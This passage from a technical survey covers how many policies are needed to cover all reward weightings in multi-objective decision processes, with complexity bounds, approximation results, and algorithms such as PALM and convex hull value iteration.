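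Such a set of paths is a covering set for two features. The nodes of the graph are the states, the edges are the actions, the features of a step are −b_e and −a_e, and the weights are (1, λ). A deterministic policy follows one path from s to t, and its value is minus the cost of that path. Discounting would shrink the costs of later edges. But if the nodes form layers, with every edge leading from one layer to the next, the agent always reaches a given node after the same number of steps, i, so we can cancel the discount by dividing the features of that node's outgoing edges by γⁱ.

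Let n be the number of nodes, and take logarithms to base 2. Carstensen proved in 1983 that some graphs require n^Ω(log n) paths, which means at least n^(c·log n) for some constant c > 0. Mulmuley and Shah simplified the proof in 2001 and showed that edge costs with O((log n)³) bits are enough. Gajjar and Radhakrishnan extended the result to planar graphs, which can be drawn without crossing edges, refuting Nikolova's conjecture that planar graphs require only polynomially many paths. Gusfield proved an upper bound of n^(log n + O(1)), so the exponent cannot grow faster than log n.

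n^(log n) equals 2^((log n)²), so it outgrows every polynomial but grows more slowly than 2ⁿ. For n = 1,024 it is about 10³⁰, compared with 10⁹ for n³ and 10³⁰⁸ for 2ⁿ. *A Survey of Exact and Approximation Algorithms for Linear-Parametric Optimization Problems* (Nemesch, Ruzika and colleagues, 2025) slightly overstates the number of paths by calling it exponential. Its practical conclusion still holds: no algorithm can list all the necessary paths in polynomial time, because the list is too long, even though finding the best path for any one λ is easy.

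The lower-bound graphs come from a recursive construction. Each round joins copies of the previous graph, which multiplies the number of nodes by a constant but the number of necessary paths by n. After m rounds there are nᵐ necessary paths, while the number of nodes is a polynomial in n times an exponential in m. If m is about log n, the exponential factor is also polynomial in n, so a graph of polynomial size requires n^(log n) paths.

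Gusfield's upper bound comes from cutting the graph in half. Every path passes through one of at most n nodes in the middle layer. For a fixed middle node, each candidate for the first or second half of the path is shortest on a single interval of λ, so it never returns once replaced. If each half goes through at most f different paths as λ increases, the two halves form fewer than 2f combinations, and all the middle nodes together allow at most 2n·f. Each halving multiplies the bound by 2n, so about log n halvings give (2n)^(log n), or n^(log n + 1), up to a constant factor.

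Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2008), in *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, carry the lower bound over to a decision process whose two objectives are the probabilities of reaching a red state and a blue state. They start from a layered graph in which each edge has two positive costs, c and d, and write h for the highest cost. When the agent takes an edge from layer i, it reaches the next node with probability 1/2 and the red state with probability

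2ⁱ(2h − c) / (8h · 2ⁿ).

The probability of the blue state has the same form, with d in place of c. The agent reaches layer i with probability 1/2ⁱ whichever path it follows, which cancels the factor 2ⁱ. Summed over the layers, the probability of ending in the red state is therefore a constant minus a fixed multiple of the path's total c, and the probability of ending in the blue state depends on its total d in the same way. The best policies for the two objectives correspond to the paths with the smallest totals. All the necessary policies are optimal for non-negative weights, so restricting the weights to the simplex does not reduce the number of policies needed, although it did with the ten right rooms.

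### When two features need only a few policies

These constructions depend on very precise numbers. If one of the two totals is always a whole number from 0 to K, at most two vertices can share each value of that total, because the middle one of any three points on a line is not a vertex. The feature polytope then has at most 2(K + 1) vertices, however finely the other total varies. For example, a feature that counts toll gates on a route through n nodes limits the set to about 2n policies. Nemesch and colleagues describe fast algorithms by Karp and Orlin for a case of this kind, in which the coefficient of λ is −1 or 0 on every edge.

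Whole-number features do not give this protection when transitions are random, because the expected totals can still be fractions. In the construction by Etessami and colleagues, the two features only record whether the agent reaches the red or the blue state, and the precise numbers are in the transition probabilities.

The number of policies needed also depends on the layout of the environment. Gajjar and Radhakrishnan point out that a planar graph fits into a grid with little increase in size, so square grids can also require a superpolynomial number of paths. For a grid of fixed width, the number of paths is polynomial in the length, although the exponent may grow with the width. For series-parallel graphs, which consist of smaller networks joined end to end or side by side, the number of paths grows only in proportion to the number of nodes.

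The worst cases take careful construction, so typical problems may need far fewer policies. *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms* studies a closely related count for the simplex method, which solves linear programs by moving from vertex to vertex of a polytope. One version of the method follows the edge of the polytope's projection, or "shadow", onto the plane of two objectives, so it is efficient if the shadow has few vertices. With two features, the feature polytope is such a shadow of the occupancy polytope. The paper concludes that the simplex method usually takes polynomial time after small random changes to the linear program. However, arbitrary changes to the flow equations would mean that they no longer describe a decision process, so this result makes small covering sets plausible for two features without proving that they are typical.

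### More than two features

For path problems, recent work has largely settled how the number of paths needed grows as features are added. Gajjar and Radhakrishnan proved an upper bound for three features, and Barth, Funke and Proissl (2022), in *An Upper Bound on the Number of Extreme Shortest Paths*, extended it to any fixed number. Chillara, Gajjar and Raja (2026), in *Shortest Paths with Linear Edge Weights*, then proved a much smaller upper bound. They observed that its exponent has the right order, because a simple extension of the earlier graphs requires n^Ω(d log n) paths. Their d leaves out the constant term, which counts as a feature here, but this does not change the order of the exponent.

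| Features | Upper bound on necessary paths | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | n^(log n + O(1)) | Gusfield |
| 3 | n^((log n)² + O(log n)) | Gajjar and Radhakrishnan |
| d | n^O((log n)^(d−1)) | Barth and colleagues |
| d | n^O(d log n) | Chillara and colleagues |

Ignoring constants, with 1,024 nodes and five features, the exponent falls from 10,000 in the third row to 50 in the last. In the last row, each additional feature multiplies the worst case by roughly the same factor, n^O(log n), instead of multiplying the exponent by log n as in the third row.

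These upper bounds apply to paths, where every action has a certain outcome. When transitions are random, the problem can be written as a linear program over the occupancy polytope, but general results about linear programs don't give a similar bound. Nemesch and colleagues cite a construction by Murty in which a linear program with n variables needs 2^(n/2) solutions as a single parameter changes. A better bound for decision processes would have to use the structure of the flow equations.

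### When every state is its own feature

When each state has its own indicator feature, covering every reward becomes the vertex discovery problem, and the number of policies needed equals the number of vertices of the polytope of state visits. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* gives this number as up to |A|^|S|.

State features can't quite reach this number. The earlier example with two states and two actions has four deterministic policies, but its polytope of state visits is a segment with only two vertices. More generally, with two actions in each of n states, the polytope has at most 2ⁿ − 2 vertices. To see why, let δ be the difference between the next-state probabilities of the two actions in a state, and let V be the vector of optimal values. The sign of δ · V determines which action is better. The entries of each δ sum to zero, so the n vectors δ lie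 in a space of n − 1 dimensions, and some linear combination of them, with coefficients that are not all zero, equals zero. The products δ · V therefore cannot all have the signs of those coefficients, or all the opposite signs, so at least two of the 2ⁿ combinations of actions cannot be unique optima.

The number of policies can still grow exponentially with the number of states. In the environment with left and right rooms, each route visits a different set of rooms and is the only optimal route when only those rooms are rewarded. This environment has 22 states and therefore needs 1,024 policies, and each further stage adds two states and doubles the number of policies. No algorithm can solve the vertex discovery problem in time polynomial in the number of states, although one might still be fast relative to the number of vertices it must list.

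### What mutual-information skills cover

Unsupervised skill learning takes a different approach to unknown rewards. It trains a set of policies, or skills, without any reward, often by maximising the mutual information between skills and states, which measures how much a visited state reveals about which skill the agent is using. If skill z has probability p(z) and spends a discounted share ρ_z(s) of its time in state s, the mutual information is

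I = Σ_z p(z) · KL(ρ_z ‖ ρ̄),

where ρ̄ is the average of the distributions ρ_z, weighted by p(z). The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(ρ_z ‖ ρ̄), the sum of ρ_z(s) · log(ρ_z(s)/ρ̄(s)) over all states, measures how far a skill's distribution is from the average. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* analyses an idealised learner that can give any probability to any policy, and counts as skills only those with positive probability.

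Every skill this learner finds lies at a vertex and is therefore optimal for some reward. If a skill were not at a vertex, the learner could replace it with a mixture of vertices that has the same average. This would leave the overall average ρ̄ unchanged but raise the mean divergence from it, because the divergence is strictly convex.

The number of skills is nevertheless small. At the maximum, all skills are equally far from ρ̄, and no other policy is farther away. The position of ρ̄ has |S| − 1 degrees of freedom, and the common distance adds one more. Each skill imposes one equation on these |S| unknowns, so there are at most |S| skills unless the vertices satisfy additional equations by coincidence or symmetry. Even then, |S| skills are enough to reach the maximum, because any weighted average of points in |S| − 1 dimensions is also a weighted average of at most |S| of them. There may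 be fewer than |S| skills, as in one of the paper's examples with three states, where the learner finds only two.

The environment with left and right rooms shows how much such a set can miss. A learner could use two skills with equal probability, one that always goes left and one that always goes right. The average ρ̄ then puts equal weight on the two rooms of each stage, so all 1,024 routes are equally far from it, and no change to the set can increase the mutual information. Using all 1,024 routes with equal probability gives the same maximum. But the two skills cover very few rewards. If the rewarded rooms alternate between left and right, each skill enters only five of the ten.

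A natural remedy is to maximise the mutual information between skills and state-action pairs, which raises the limit on the number of skills from |S| to |S| · |A|. But in the paper's example with three states and four actions, this covers only three of the six vertices of the polytope of state visits, the same number as before. The additional skills may take different actions without visiting the states in new proportions.

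The average ρ̄ also has a guarantee as a starting point for further learning. In the paper's model, an agent starts from a state distribution ρ, learns the reward, and moves to another distribution ρ*. Its loss is the regret of ρ* plus KL(ρ* ‖ ρ), which represents the effort of adapting. The agent can always move to an optimal distribution ρ⁺, which has no regret and so gives a loss of KL(ρ⁺ ‖ ρ). For the reward log ρ⁺ − log ρ, no other choice gives a lower loss. The worst-case loss is therefore the largest KL(ρ⁺ ‖ ρ) over all achievable distributions ρ⁺, and by a classical result in information theory, the average ρ̄ from maximising mutual information minimises it. The model assumes that the agent can adjust its state distribution directly and exactly, whereas a real agent has to collect data and change its policy. The set-max policy doesn't adapt, so this result gives no bound on its regret.

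## How small can the set be if a small loss is allowed?

Exact coverage requires a policy for every vertex of the feature polytope, even if leaving one out would lose almost no reward. When a polytope with two features has very many vertices, almost all of them lie very close to the line between their neighbours, and a designer who accepts a small loss can skip them. The number of policies needed then depends on the number of features and on the allowed loss relative to the range of feature totals, but not on the number of states.

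### Regret as a distance

Let K be the convex hull of the feature totals in a policy set, the set of all their weighted averages. Under any weights w, the set-max policy obtains at least w · y for every point y in K, because the best member of a set is never worse than an average of its members. So if the policy set lacks a vertex u, it falls short of u by at most w · (u − y) for any y in K.

Suppose the weight set contains every w whose norm is at most 1. The largest value of w · (u − y) over these weights is, by definition, the dual norm of u − y. The minimax theorem gives

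max over w of min over y of w · (u − y) = min over y of max over w of w · (u − y),

because w and y range over bounded convex sets and the expression is linear in each. The left side is the most by which the set can fall short of u. The right side is the distance from u to K in the dual norm. The largest regret of the set is therefore the distance from K to the farthest vertex.

Yang proves this formula for reward weights between −1 and 1, where the distance is the sum of the absolute differences in each feature. In one of Yang's examples, the agent keeps the outcomes (0, 0) and (2, 4) and drops (1, 3). The dropped outcome is at distance 4 from (0, 0) and 2 from (2, 4), but only 1/2 from their weighted average (1.5, 3), so the largest regret is 1/2. The agent never has to carry out this mixture, because for any reward weights, one of the two kept outcomes is worth at least as much.

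The same argument works for the simplex, even though it is not the unit ball of a norm, with max over w of w · (u − y), which is the largest shortfall in any single feature. For the set {A, C} in the robot example, K is the line from (8, 0) to (0, 8). The nearest point to B = (6, 5) is (4.5, 3.5), which falls short by 1.5 in each colour, so the largest regret is 1.5. The next table compares three weight sets.

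| Weight set | Distance | Vertex farthest from {A, C} | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | Largest shortfall in one feature | B | 1.5 |
| Unit ball | Straight-line distance | D | 2.83 |
| Each weight from −1 to 1 | Sum of absolute differences | D | 4 |

### Covering the weights with a grid

A simple way to build a set with small regret is to choose a grid of weight vectors and find an optimal policy for each. Let π be optimal for grid weights w, and let u be the best vertex for some other weights v. The regret of π at v is

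v · (u − ψ(π)) = (v − w) · (u − ψ(π)) + w · (u − ψ(π)).

The last term is zero or negative because π is optimal for w. The regret is therefore at most (v − w) · (u − ψ(π)), which shrinks in proportion to the distance between v and w.

If the features are scaled so that every total lies between 0 and 1, and the weights come from the simplex, the regret is at most the sum of the absolute differences between v and w. If the grid contains all weight vectors whose entries are multiples of 1/m, every v is within d/(2m) of a grid point by this measure. Setting m = d/(2ε) therefore keeps the loss to at most ε, and the grid has C(m + d − 1, d − 1) points.

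| Features | Loss allowed | Grid points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 11 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 101 |
| 8 | 0.1 | 62.9 million |
| 8 | 0.01 | 3.5 × 10¹⁴ |

For small ε, the number of grid points grows like (1/ε)^(d−1). This is only an upper bound on the number of policies, since one policy is often optimal at many grid points.

### Approximating the polytope

The grid argument is wasteful because it is based on the worst case, where a small change in the weights moves the optimal policy right across the polytope. Suppose there are two features, the weights can be any vector of length 1, and the feature polytope has so many vertices that it is almost a circle of radius 1. Turning the weights by a small angle θ moves the optimal point by about θ, almost at right angles to the weights, so the old policy loses only about θ²/2. For a loss of at most 0.01, the grid argument gives 629 equally spaced directions,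 but 23 are enough.

The same saving applies to every convex body. *Optimal Area-Sensitive Bounds for Polytope Approximation* (2023) cites two classical results for a body of diameter Δ in d dimensions. Dudley showed that a polytope with O((Δ/ε)^((d−1)/2)) faces can approximate the body to within ε, and Bronshteyn and Ivanov proved the same bound for the number of vertices. The error in both results is the straight-line distance, which equals the largest regret over the unit ball by the formula above. The vertices of the approximating polytope correspond to policies.

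The short proof in *A Proof of Dudley's Convex Approximation* (Har-Peled and Jones, 2019) shows where the halved exponent comes from. It surrounds the body with a large sphere and spreads points over it at a spacing proportional to √ε rather than ε. Each point gives a flat face that touches the body where the body is closest to that point. The error grows with the square of the spacing, as it does for the circle, so this spacing is fine enough to keep the error within ε.

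Ignoring constants, a loss of 1% of the diameter requires about 10 policies with two features and 10⁷ with eight, compared with 100 and 10¹⁴ for the grid. The constants also depend on the number of features. *Thrifty approximations of convex bodies by polytopes* (2012) makes this dependence explicit for bodies that are symmetric about a centre. It shows that, for small ε, ((γ/√ε) · ln(1/ε))^d vertices are enough, where γ is the same for every d. A standard volume argument gives about (3/ε)^d.

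The approximating set can consist entirely of deterministic policies. *Near-Optimal ε-Kernel Construction and Related Problems* (2017) considers subsets of a given list of points that preserve its width in every direction up to a factor of 1 − ε. For policies, this means the regret at any weights is at most ε times the difference between the best and worst policies' values at those weights. A subset of O(1/ε^((d−1)/2)) points is enough, however long the list is.

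With two features, the parametric shortest path problem can therefore require n^(log n) policies for exact coverage but only about 1/√ε for a loss of ε relative to the range of values. The exponent (d − 1)/2 cannot be improved in general, because it is needed when the feature polytope is close to a ball. This happens, for example, when an agent makes a single choice among many actions whose feature totals are spread evenly over a sphere.

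### Percentage losses

A loss of 0.1 is trivial if the optimum is 100 but serious if it is 0.2. A multiplicative guarantee instead requires

V_Π(w) ≥ (1 − ε) · V(w) for every w in W.

Measuring loss as a percentage of the optimal value makes sense only where that value is positive. The choice between absolute and percentage loss can also change which set is best. On the simplex, {A, C} loses at most 1.5, which occurs at even weights and is 27% of the optimum of 5.5. {B, C} loses at most 2, which occurs when only red items count and is 25% of the optimum of 8. {A, C} is therefore the better pair by absolute loss, and {B, C} by percentage.

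When features and weights are non-negative, covering every reward to within a small percentage loss is little harder than covering it to within a small absolute loss. We can rescale each of the d features so that its highest achievable total is 1, and adjust the weights to match. When the weights sum to 1, at least one is 1/d or more, and the policy that maximises the corresponding feature is worth at least 1/d. The optimum is therefore at least 1/d, so an absolute loss of ε/d is at most a fraction ε of it.

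The same order of growth appears in database research. *Efficient Algorithms for k-Regret Minimizing Sets* (Agarwal, Kumar and colleagues, 2017) describes how to find a short list of items, such as cars or phones, that includes a nearly best item for any user's non-negative weights. The lists have O(1/ε^((d−1)/2)) items, compared with O(1/ε^(d−1)) in earlier work.

*On the Approximability of Trade-offs and Optimal Access of Web Sources* (Papadimitriou and Yannakakis, 2000) gives a stronger guarantee, which applies to each objective separately. For every achievable outcome, its approximate Pareto curve contains one that is within a factor of 1 + ε of it in every objective. This also protects users with non-linear preferences. We can limit the size of such a curve if every total lies between m and M. For all but one of the features, we divide this range into intervals whose ends differ by a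 factor of 1 + ε. In each resulting cell, we keep the outcome with the highest total for the remaining feature. If M is 1,000 times m and ε is 0.1, there are 73 intervals per feature, which gives 73 cells for two features and about 10¹³ for eight.

| Guarantee | Order of the bound for fixed d |
|---|---|
| Absolute loss, grid of weights | (1/ε)^(d−1) |
| Absolute loss, polytope approximation | (1/ε)^((d−1)/2) |
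| Percentage loss for non-negative features and weights | (1/ε)^((d−1)/2) |
| Percentage loss in every feature separately | (log(M/m)/ε)^(d−1) |

All four bounds are exponential in the number of features, while the range M/m enters only through its logarithm.

Decision processes are also computationally easier than many other multi-objective problems. *The Complexity of Multiobjective Optimization*, a talk abstract, states that when the objectives are linear and the feasible region is convex, approximating the multi-objective problem is equivalent to approximating the single-objective one. The occupancy polytope is convex, and standard planning methods solve the problem for any single reward. Chatterjee, Majumdar and Henzinger showed in 2006 that, for a fixed number of discounted objectives, an algorithm can approximate the Pareto curve in time polynomial in the size of the decision process.

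### Adapting the set to the problem

The worst-case bounds describe round polytopes, and a particular problem may need far fewer policies. *How good is the Chord algorithm?* (2013) therefore compares the number of optimisations an algorithm uses with the size of the smallest set that keeps the loss within the required percentage. If each optimisation yields one policy, any algorithm needs at least as many optimisations as there are policies in this set.

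In *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2026), the policies are large language models and the features are scores for qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Optimising for new weights can require another training run, which is a strong reason to keep the set small. The objective also subtracts a penalty for moving away from the original model. This penalty counts equally under all weights, so it acts as an extra feature with a fixed weight, and the geometry stays the same.

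Their algorithm, PALM (Portfolio of Aligned LLMs), begins with a grid of simplex weights. It sets one weight to 1, chooses the others from the values 0, α, α(1 + μ), α(1 + μ)², … , 1, and rescales the result to sum to one. The spacing is therefore proportional to the weight, except close to zero, where it is constant. An evenly spaced grid can change small weights by a large factor. With steps of 0.1, for example, it may double a weight of 0.05 by rounding it to 0.1.

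PALM then checks whether the policies it already has cover each grid point v. Calculating the best value R(v) among these policies is easy. The optimum at v is unknown without another training run, so PALM computes an upper bound U(v), the smallest of three bounds:

- The optimum at v exceeds the optimum at a solved weight vector w by at most R_max times the largest difference between their entries, where R_max is the highest total of absolute expected scores that any policy reaches.
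- If v is a weighted average of solved weight vectors, the optimum at v is at most the same average of their optima, because a maximum of linear functions is convex.
- If w is close to v, the policy for w loses little at v, so the optimum at v can't be far above that policy's value there.

PALM counts a grid point v as covered if R(v) is at least (1 − μ₁) · U(v) − α₁, where μ₁ and α₁ are the tolerances for this stage. It then optimises for the uncovered point that misses this condition by the most. U and R coincide at every solved point, so PALM never solves the same point twice. Finally, it prunes the set greedily, repeatedly keeping the policy that covers the most grid points not yet covered.

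The robot example shows how the convexity bound works. Suppose the grid has red weights of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and the tolerance is an absolute loss of 0.75. Optimising at the two ends gives route C at 0 and route A at 1, each worth 8. The upper bound at 0.5 is then 8, but both routes are worth only 4 there, so the algorithm optimises at that point and finds route B, worth 5.5. At 0.75, the upper bound is now the average of 8 and 5.5, which is 6.75. Route A is worth 6 there, so its loss is within the tolerance. The same numbers hold for C at 0.25. Three optimisations therefore certify all five grid points. The bound overstates the loss at 0.25 and 0.75, where the true regret is zero. Optimistic linear support, discussed later, uses similar bounds but tests corner weights instead of a fixed grid.

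With an exact optimiser, PALM's final set has at most

d · (2 + (6/μ) · ln(1/α))^(d−1)

policies. The loss is at most 2μ times the optimum, plus 3dα · R_max and 2μ times the largest penalty. With μ = 0.05 and α = 0.01, the limit is about 1,100 policies for two features and 10²⁰ for eight. The exponent is d − 1 because the proof counts grid points, so the bound lacks the saving from polytope approximation. If each user cares about at most S of the d qualities, PALM can use a separate grid for each choice of S qualities, and for fixed S the bound then grows only polynomially with d.

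The proof treats the expected scores as non-negative, and the percentage guarantee can fail otherwise. Suppose two policies have totals (10, −10) and (0, 0). At weights (0.5, 0.5) both are worth 0, so an optimiser may return the second. At (0.55, 0.45) the first is worth 1 and the second is still worth 0, so using the second loses 100% of the achievable value. The argument for nearby weights would limit this loss to about 22%.

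Kim and colleagues tested PALM on four tasks. They fine-tuned models for two and combined existing models during text generation for the other two. The next table shows the largest final set for each task. The last three columns give the worst percentage loss on separate test weights for PALM, for a set of the same size built from evenly spaced weights, and for one built from random weights.

| Task | Features | Grid points | Policies optimised | Policies kept | PALM | Even | Random |
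|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: brevity and helpfulness | 2 | 13 | 6–13 | 3 | 2.3% | 4.5% | 6.4% |
| Safety | 2 | 25 | 8 | 4 | 0.04% | 1.0% | 53% |
| Assistant: helpfulness, harmlessness, humour | 3 | 61 | 14 | 6 | 0.0% | 1.0% | 26% |
| HelpSteer: four quality scores | 4 | 14,911 | 11–12 | 5 | 6.8% | 15% | 41% |

In the HelpSteer row, about a dozen training runs replaced almost 15,000, which shows how far typical problems can be from the worst case. Kim and colleagues chose the four scores from a list of 19 for their low correlation. When they tested the same sets on weights over all 19 scores, the worst loss for three policies rose only from 14% to 17%. These scores can be negative, so the percentage guarantee doesn't apply to this task, but the measured losses are still informative.

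The comparison favours PALM in some respects. PALM optimised more policies than it kept, while the other methods optimised only the ones they used. The gap narrowed when Kim and colleagues gave an evenly spaced grid the same search and pruning, with a similar number of optimisations. In the mathematics task, with three policies and matched training runs, the worst losses were 2.2% for PALM and 3.3% for the even grid. With three or more features, the "even" sets were also drawn at random from a small grid, which may explain why a set of five lost 14% in the assistant task while a set of four lost only 4.5%. Losses were measured at only 20 to 200 test weights, so the true worst losses may be higher.

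### Covering behaviour instead of rewards

Mutti, Del Col and Restelli (2022), in *Reward-Free Policy Space Compression for Reinforcement Learning*, also replace a large space of policies with a small set, but they require every policy to have a similar one in the set. They measure similarity with the exponentiated Rényi divergence between occupancy measures,

D₂(μ ‖ μ′) = Σₛ,ₐ μ(s, a)² / μ′(s, a),

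which is 1 when the two are identical. A set is a σ-compression if, for every policy with occupancy measure μ, it contains one with occupancy measure μ′ such that D₂(μ ‖ μ′) ≤ σ.

They chose this measure because it controls how well the agent can evaluate one policy with data from another. To estimate the value of a new policy, the agent reweights each observed state and action by μ/μ′, and the variance of these ratios is D₂ − 1. A σ-compression therefore lets the agent evaluate every policy with data from the policies in the set, and the error shrinks as the agent collects more data.

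This aim leads to a very different set than coverage does. If a policy never takes some action, D₂ is infinite for every policy that does take it. The members of a compression must therefore randomise, whereas the vertices of the feature polytope come from deterministic policies. A compression must also have a member close to each policy, while coverage only requires the set's convex hull to come close to each vertex.

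Suppose there is one state with two actions. A policy that chooses between them by tossing a fair coin is a σ-compression for σ = 2 by itself, because D₂ from any other policy is at most 2. But if one action earns 1 and the other −1, the coin-tossing policy earns 0 on average, while the best policy earns 1 at every step. Covering both this reward and its opposite requires two deterministic policies.

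Mutti and colleagues bound the regret of a compression by R/(1 − γ) · √(log σ), where R here is the largest absolute reward. With natural logarithms, the coin violates this bound, because its regret is R/(1 − γ) and the bound is only √(ln 2) ≈ 0.83 times that. The standard inequality between divergence and total absolute difference gives a factor of √(2 · ln σ) instead, which is 1.18 for the coin.

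Finding the smallest compression is NP-hard, so Mutti and colleagues treat the problem as a game. One player adjusts K policies while an opponent looks for the policy that those K policies cover worst. Once the game converges, a linear program computes an upper bound on the largest remaining divergence. If the bound exceeds σ, the algorithm adds another policy.

One test used River Swim, a chain of six states in which swimming upstream often fails. With σ = 10, two policies would have met the requirement, but the algorithm stopped at three because the linear program overestimates the divergence. A learner restricted to these three policies found the best of them in fewer than five rounds. Three policies selected uniformly from the original space performed much worse, and 20 selected the same way took far longer to search. The regret bound can't explain this success, because at σ = 10 it allows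 a loss of at least 1.5 · R/(1 − γ), more than any policy can lose when rewards are non-negative, as they were in this test.

*Statistical Analysis of Policy Space Compression Problem* (Molaei, Restelli and colleagues, 2024) studies how much data an agent needs to learn a compression accurately. It simplifies the analysis by measuring error as the sum of absolute differences between occupancy measures. By the distance formula, this sum is also the natural measure for regret when each state-action reward lies between −1 and 1.

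### The best set of a fixed size

A designer who can prepare only k policies, like the rescue team's planner, wants the set of k policies that minimizes the largest regret. For the robot on the simplex, the best single route is B and the best pair is {A, C}.

Adding one policy at a time can miss the best set. A greedy designer who starts with B would add C, reducing the regret to 2, and never find {A, C}. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2021) explain why in *Efficient Processing of k-regret Minimization Queries with Theoretical Guarantees*. For any single weight vector, the value of a set is submodular, meaning that a new member helps a larger set no more than a smaller one. The worst case over several weight vectors does not have this property. If the options are (1, 0) and (0, 1), either one alone is worth nothing under some weights, so adding the first leaves the worst case at zero, while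 adding the second raises it to the optimum.

Greedy selection works better for averages, because an average of submodular functions is submodular. If values are non-negative, greedily choosing k policies from a list achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the highest average value that any k of them can achieve. This guarantee applies to value, so the average regret can still be many times larger than that of the best k policies.

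How hard it is to find the best set depends on the number of features. With two features, *Fast and Exact Convex Hull Simplification* (2021) gives fast exact algorithms for finding the best k points and for finding the fewest points that keep the error within a given limit. With three or more, *GRMR* (2020) proves that the problem is NP-hard for percentage regret when the weights can point in any direction. Agarwal and colleagues prove a similar result with three features for a weaker target, which compares the set with the second-best or a lower-ranked item on the full list instead of the best.

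These algorithms take a list of points as input, which may be too long to write down for decision processes. The problem is also harder when each choice brings several outcomes with it. Yang shows that finding the smallest adequate menu of first actions is NP-complete even with two features, because each action covers a group of vertices, so the designer has to solve a set cover problem.

If a somewhat larger set is acceptable, efficient methods exist for any fixed number of features. Agarwal and colleagues find a set of O(k log k) items whose regret is at most twice that of the best k items. Their method tests many weight vectors, identifies the items that are good enough for each, and greedily picks items until the set contains a good enough item for every tested vector.

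Randomised policies cannot shrink an exact covering set, but they can help when some loss is allowed. A robot that takes route B with probability 8/9 and route C otherwise has average totals of (5.33, 5.33), and its largest regret on the simplex is 2.67, compared with 3 for B alone. The improvement is larger with two policies. If one takes A 55% of the time and B otherwise, and the other takes C 70% of the time and B otherwise, the largest regret falls from 1.5 to 0.91. Neither policy is optimal for any single colour, but the line between their average totals is closer to each of A, B and C than the line from A to C is to B.

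## How can the set be computed when the dynamics are known?

A planner that knows the transition probabilities can find the vertices of the feature polytope without evaluating every deterministic policy. It can build sets of achievable totals backwards from the end of a plan, follow the polytope's edges from one vertex to the next, or use an ordinary single-reward planner to search for points outside the part it has already found. All three methods are exact, but they slow down for different reasons.

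### Convex hull value iteration

Ordinary value iteration repeatedly sets the value of each action to the reward of the present step plus γ times the expected best value at the next state. Barrett and Narayanan (2008), in *Learning All Optimal Policies with Multiple Criteria*, replaced each of these values with a set of vectors. Their Q(s, a) holds the vertices of the feature totals that the agent can achieve after taking action a in state s, and the update is

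Q(s, a) ← φ̄(s, a) + γ · Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) · hull(all Q(s′, a′)),

where "hull" merges the sets for all next actions a′ and keeps only the vertices of their convex hull. To add two sets, the planner adds every point of one to every point of the other and prunes the result in the same way.

Suppose γ = 0.5 and a robot has two actions. The first collects a red item and leads to room X or room Y with equal probability. The second collects a blue item and leads to room Z. Earlier backups gave the (red, blue) sets {(8, 0), (0, 8)} for X, {(4, 0), (0, 8)} for Y and {(4, 3), (0, 7)} for Z.

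| Step | Points |
|---|---|
| Multiply X's set by 0.5 · 0.5 | (2, 0), (0, 2) |
| Multiply Y's set by 0.5 · 0.5 | (1, 0), (0, 2) |
| Add these two sets and the red item | (4, 0), (3, 2), (2, 2), (1, 4) |
| Multiply Z's set by 0.5 and add the blue item | (2, 2.5), (0, 4.5) |
| Merge the two actions and prune | (4, 0), (3, 2), (2, 2), (1, 4), (0, 4.5) |

The point (3, 2) belongs to a plan that goes for red items from X and blue items from Y. Pruning removes (2, 2.5), which lies between (2, 2) and the midpoint of (3, 2) and (1, 4). If the weights come from the simplex, the planner can also drop (2, 2), which is best only when both weights are negative. *Convex Hull Monte-Carlo Tree-Search* (Painter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020) describes a version that discards only Pareto-dominated points. That version would keep (2, 2.5), although no linear reward requires it.

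The backup is correct because the robot can choose its continuation separately in each room. For any fixed weights, this makes the maximum of the sum equal to the sum of the maxima, which is what ordinary value iteration computes. At weights (0.6, 0.4), for example, the best values in X and Y are 4.8 and 3.2, so the first action is worth 0.6 + 0.25 · (4.8 + 3.2) = 2.6, which is also the value of (3, 2). Barrett and Narayanan conclude that their method converges exactly as fast as value iteration for every weight vector.

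The sets grow mainly when transitions are random. With two features, adding sets of m and n vertices gives at most m + n vertices, but with three features all m · n sums can be vertices. Barrett and Narayanan bound the time to add two hulls of n points each by O(n^(2⌊d/2⌋)), where d is the number of features and ⌊d/2⌋ is d/2 rounded down. For 100 points and four features, each addition takes on the order of 10⁸ operations. They consider up to about five features manageable, which is optimistic unless the hulls are small. The exponent comes from constructing the faces of the hull. A planner can avoid this by using a linear program to check whether each sum is the unique best point for some weights, but it still has to process every sum.

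The method gives the exact answer when the number of steps is fixed, but with discounting it only approaches that answer, and extra points can persist. Suppose that an agent can stay where it is and earn a blue item at each step, or leave, earning nothing on that step and a red item on each later one. With γ = 0.5 and red as the first coordinate, the true polytope has two vertices, (0, 2) and (1, 0). After three backups from zero, the set has three points, (0, 1.75), (0, 1.5) and (0.75, 0). The extra point, (0, 1.5), comes from staying for two steps and leaving on the last. The gap between the first two points halves with each backup but never reaches zero. Barrett and Narayanan expect each hull to end up with exactly one point per optimal policy, but that doesn't happen here, so an implementation may need a rule for merging near-duplicates.

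In the paper's own test, an agent carries two resources home through a grid with two enemy squares. Each time it enters an enemy square, it has a 10% chance of being attacked and sent home empty-handed. The three features are attacks and deliveries of each resource. Six policies cover all non-negative weights on these features. Three of them fetch only the first resource and differ in how often they cross an enemy square: twice, once or never.

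Because every state has its own sets, the agent can act optimally from any starting point by choosing the action whose set contains the highest value under the revealed weights. Computing sets for every state is wasteful if the agent always starts in the same place. Painter and colleagues instead search forwards from the start and store a set of points at each node of the search tree. They use an example to show why storing a single average vector is not enough. Two actions lead to totals of (0, 4) and (4, 0), and a third lets the agent choose between (6, 0) and (0, 6). If the search has tried both options equally often, the third action's average is (3, 3), so an agent that values only the second feature would choose the first action and get 4 instead of 6. Their tree search scales better than convex hull value iteration for a given computing budget, but it approximates the sets by sampling.

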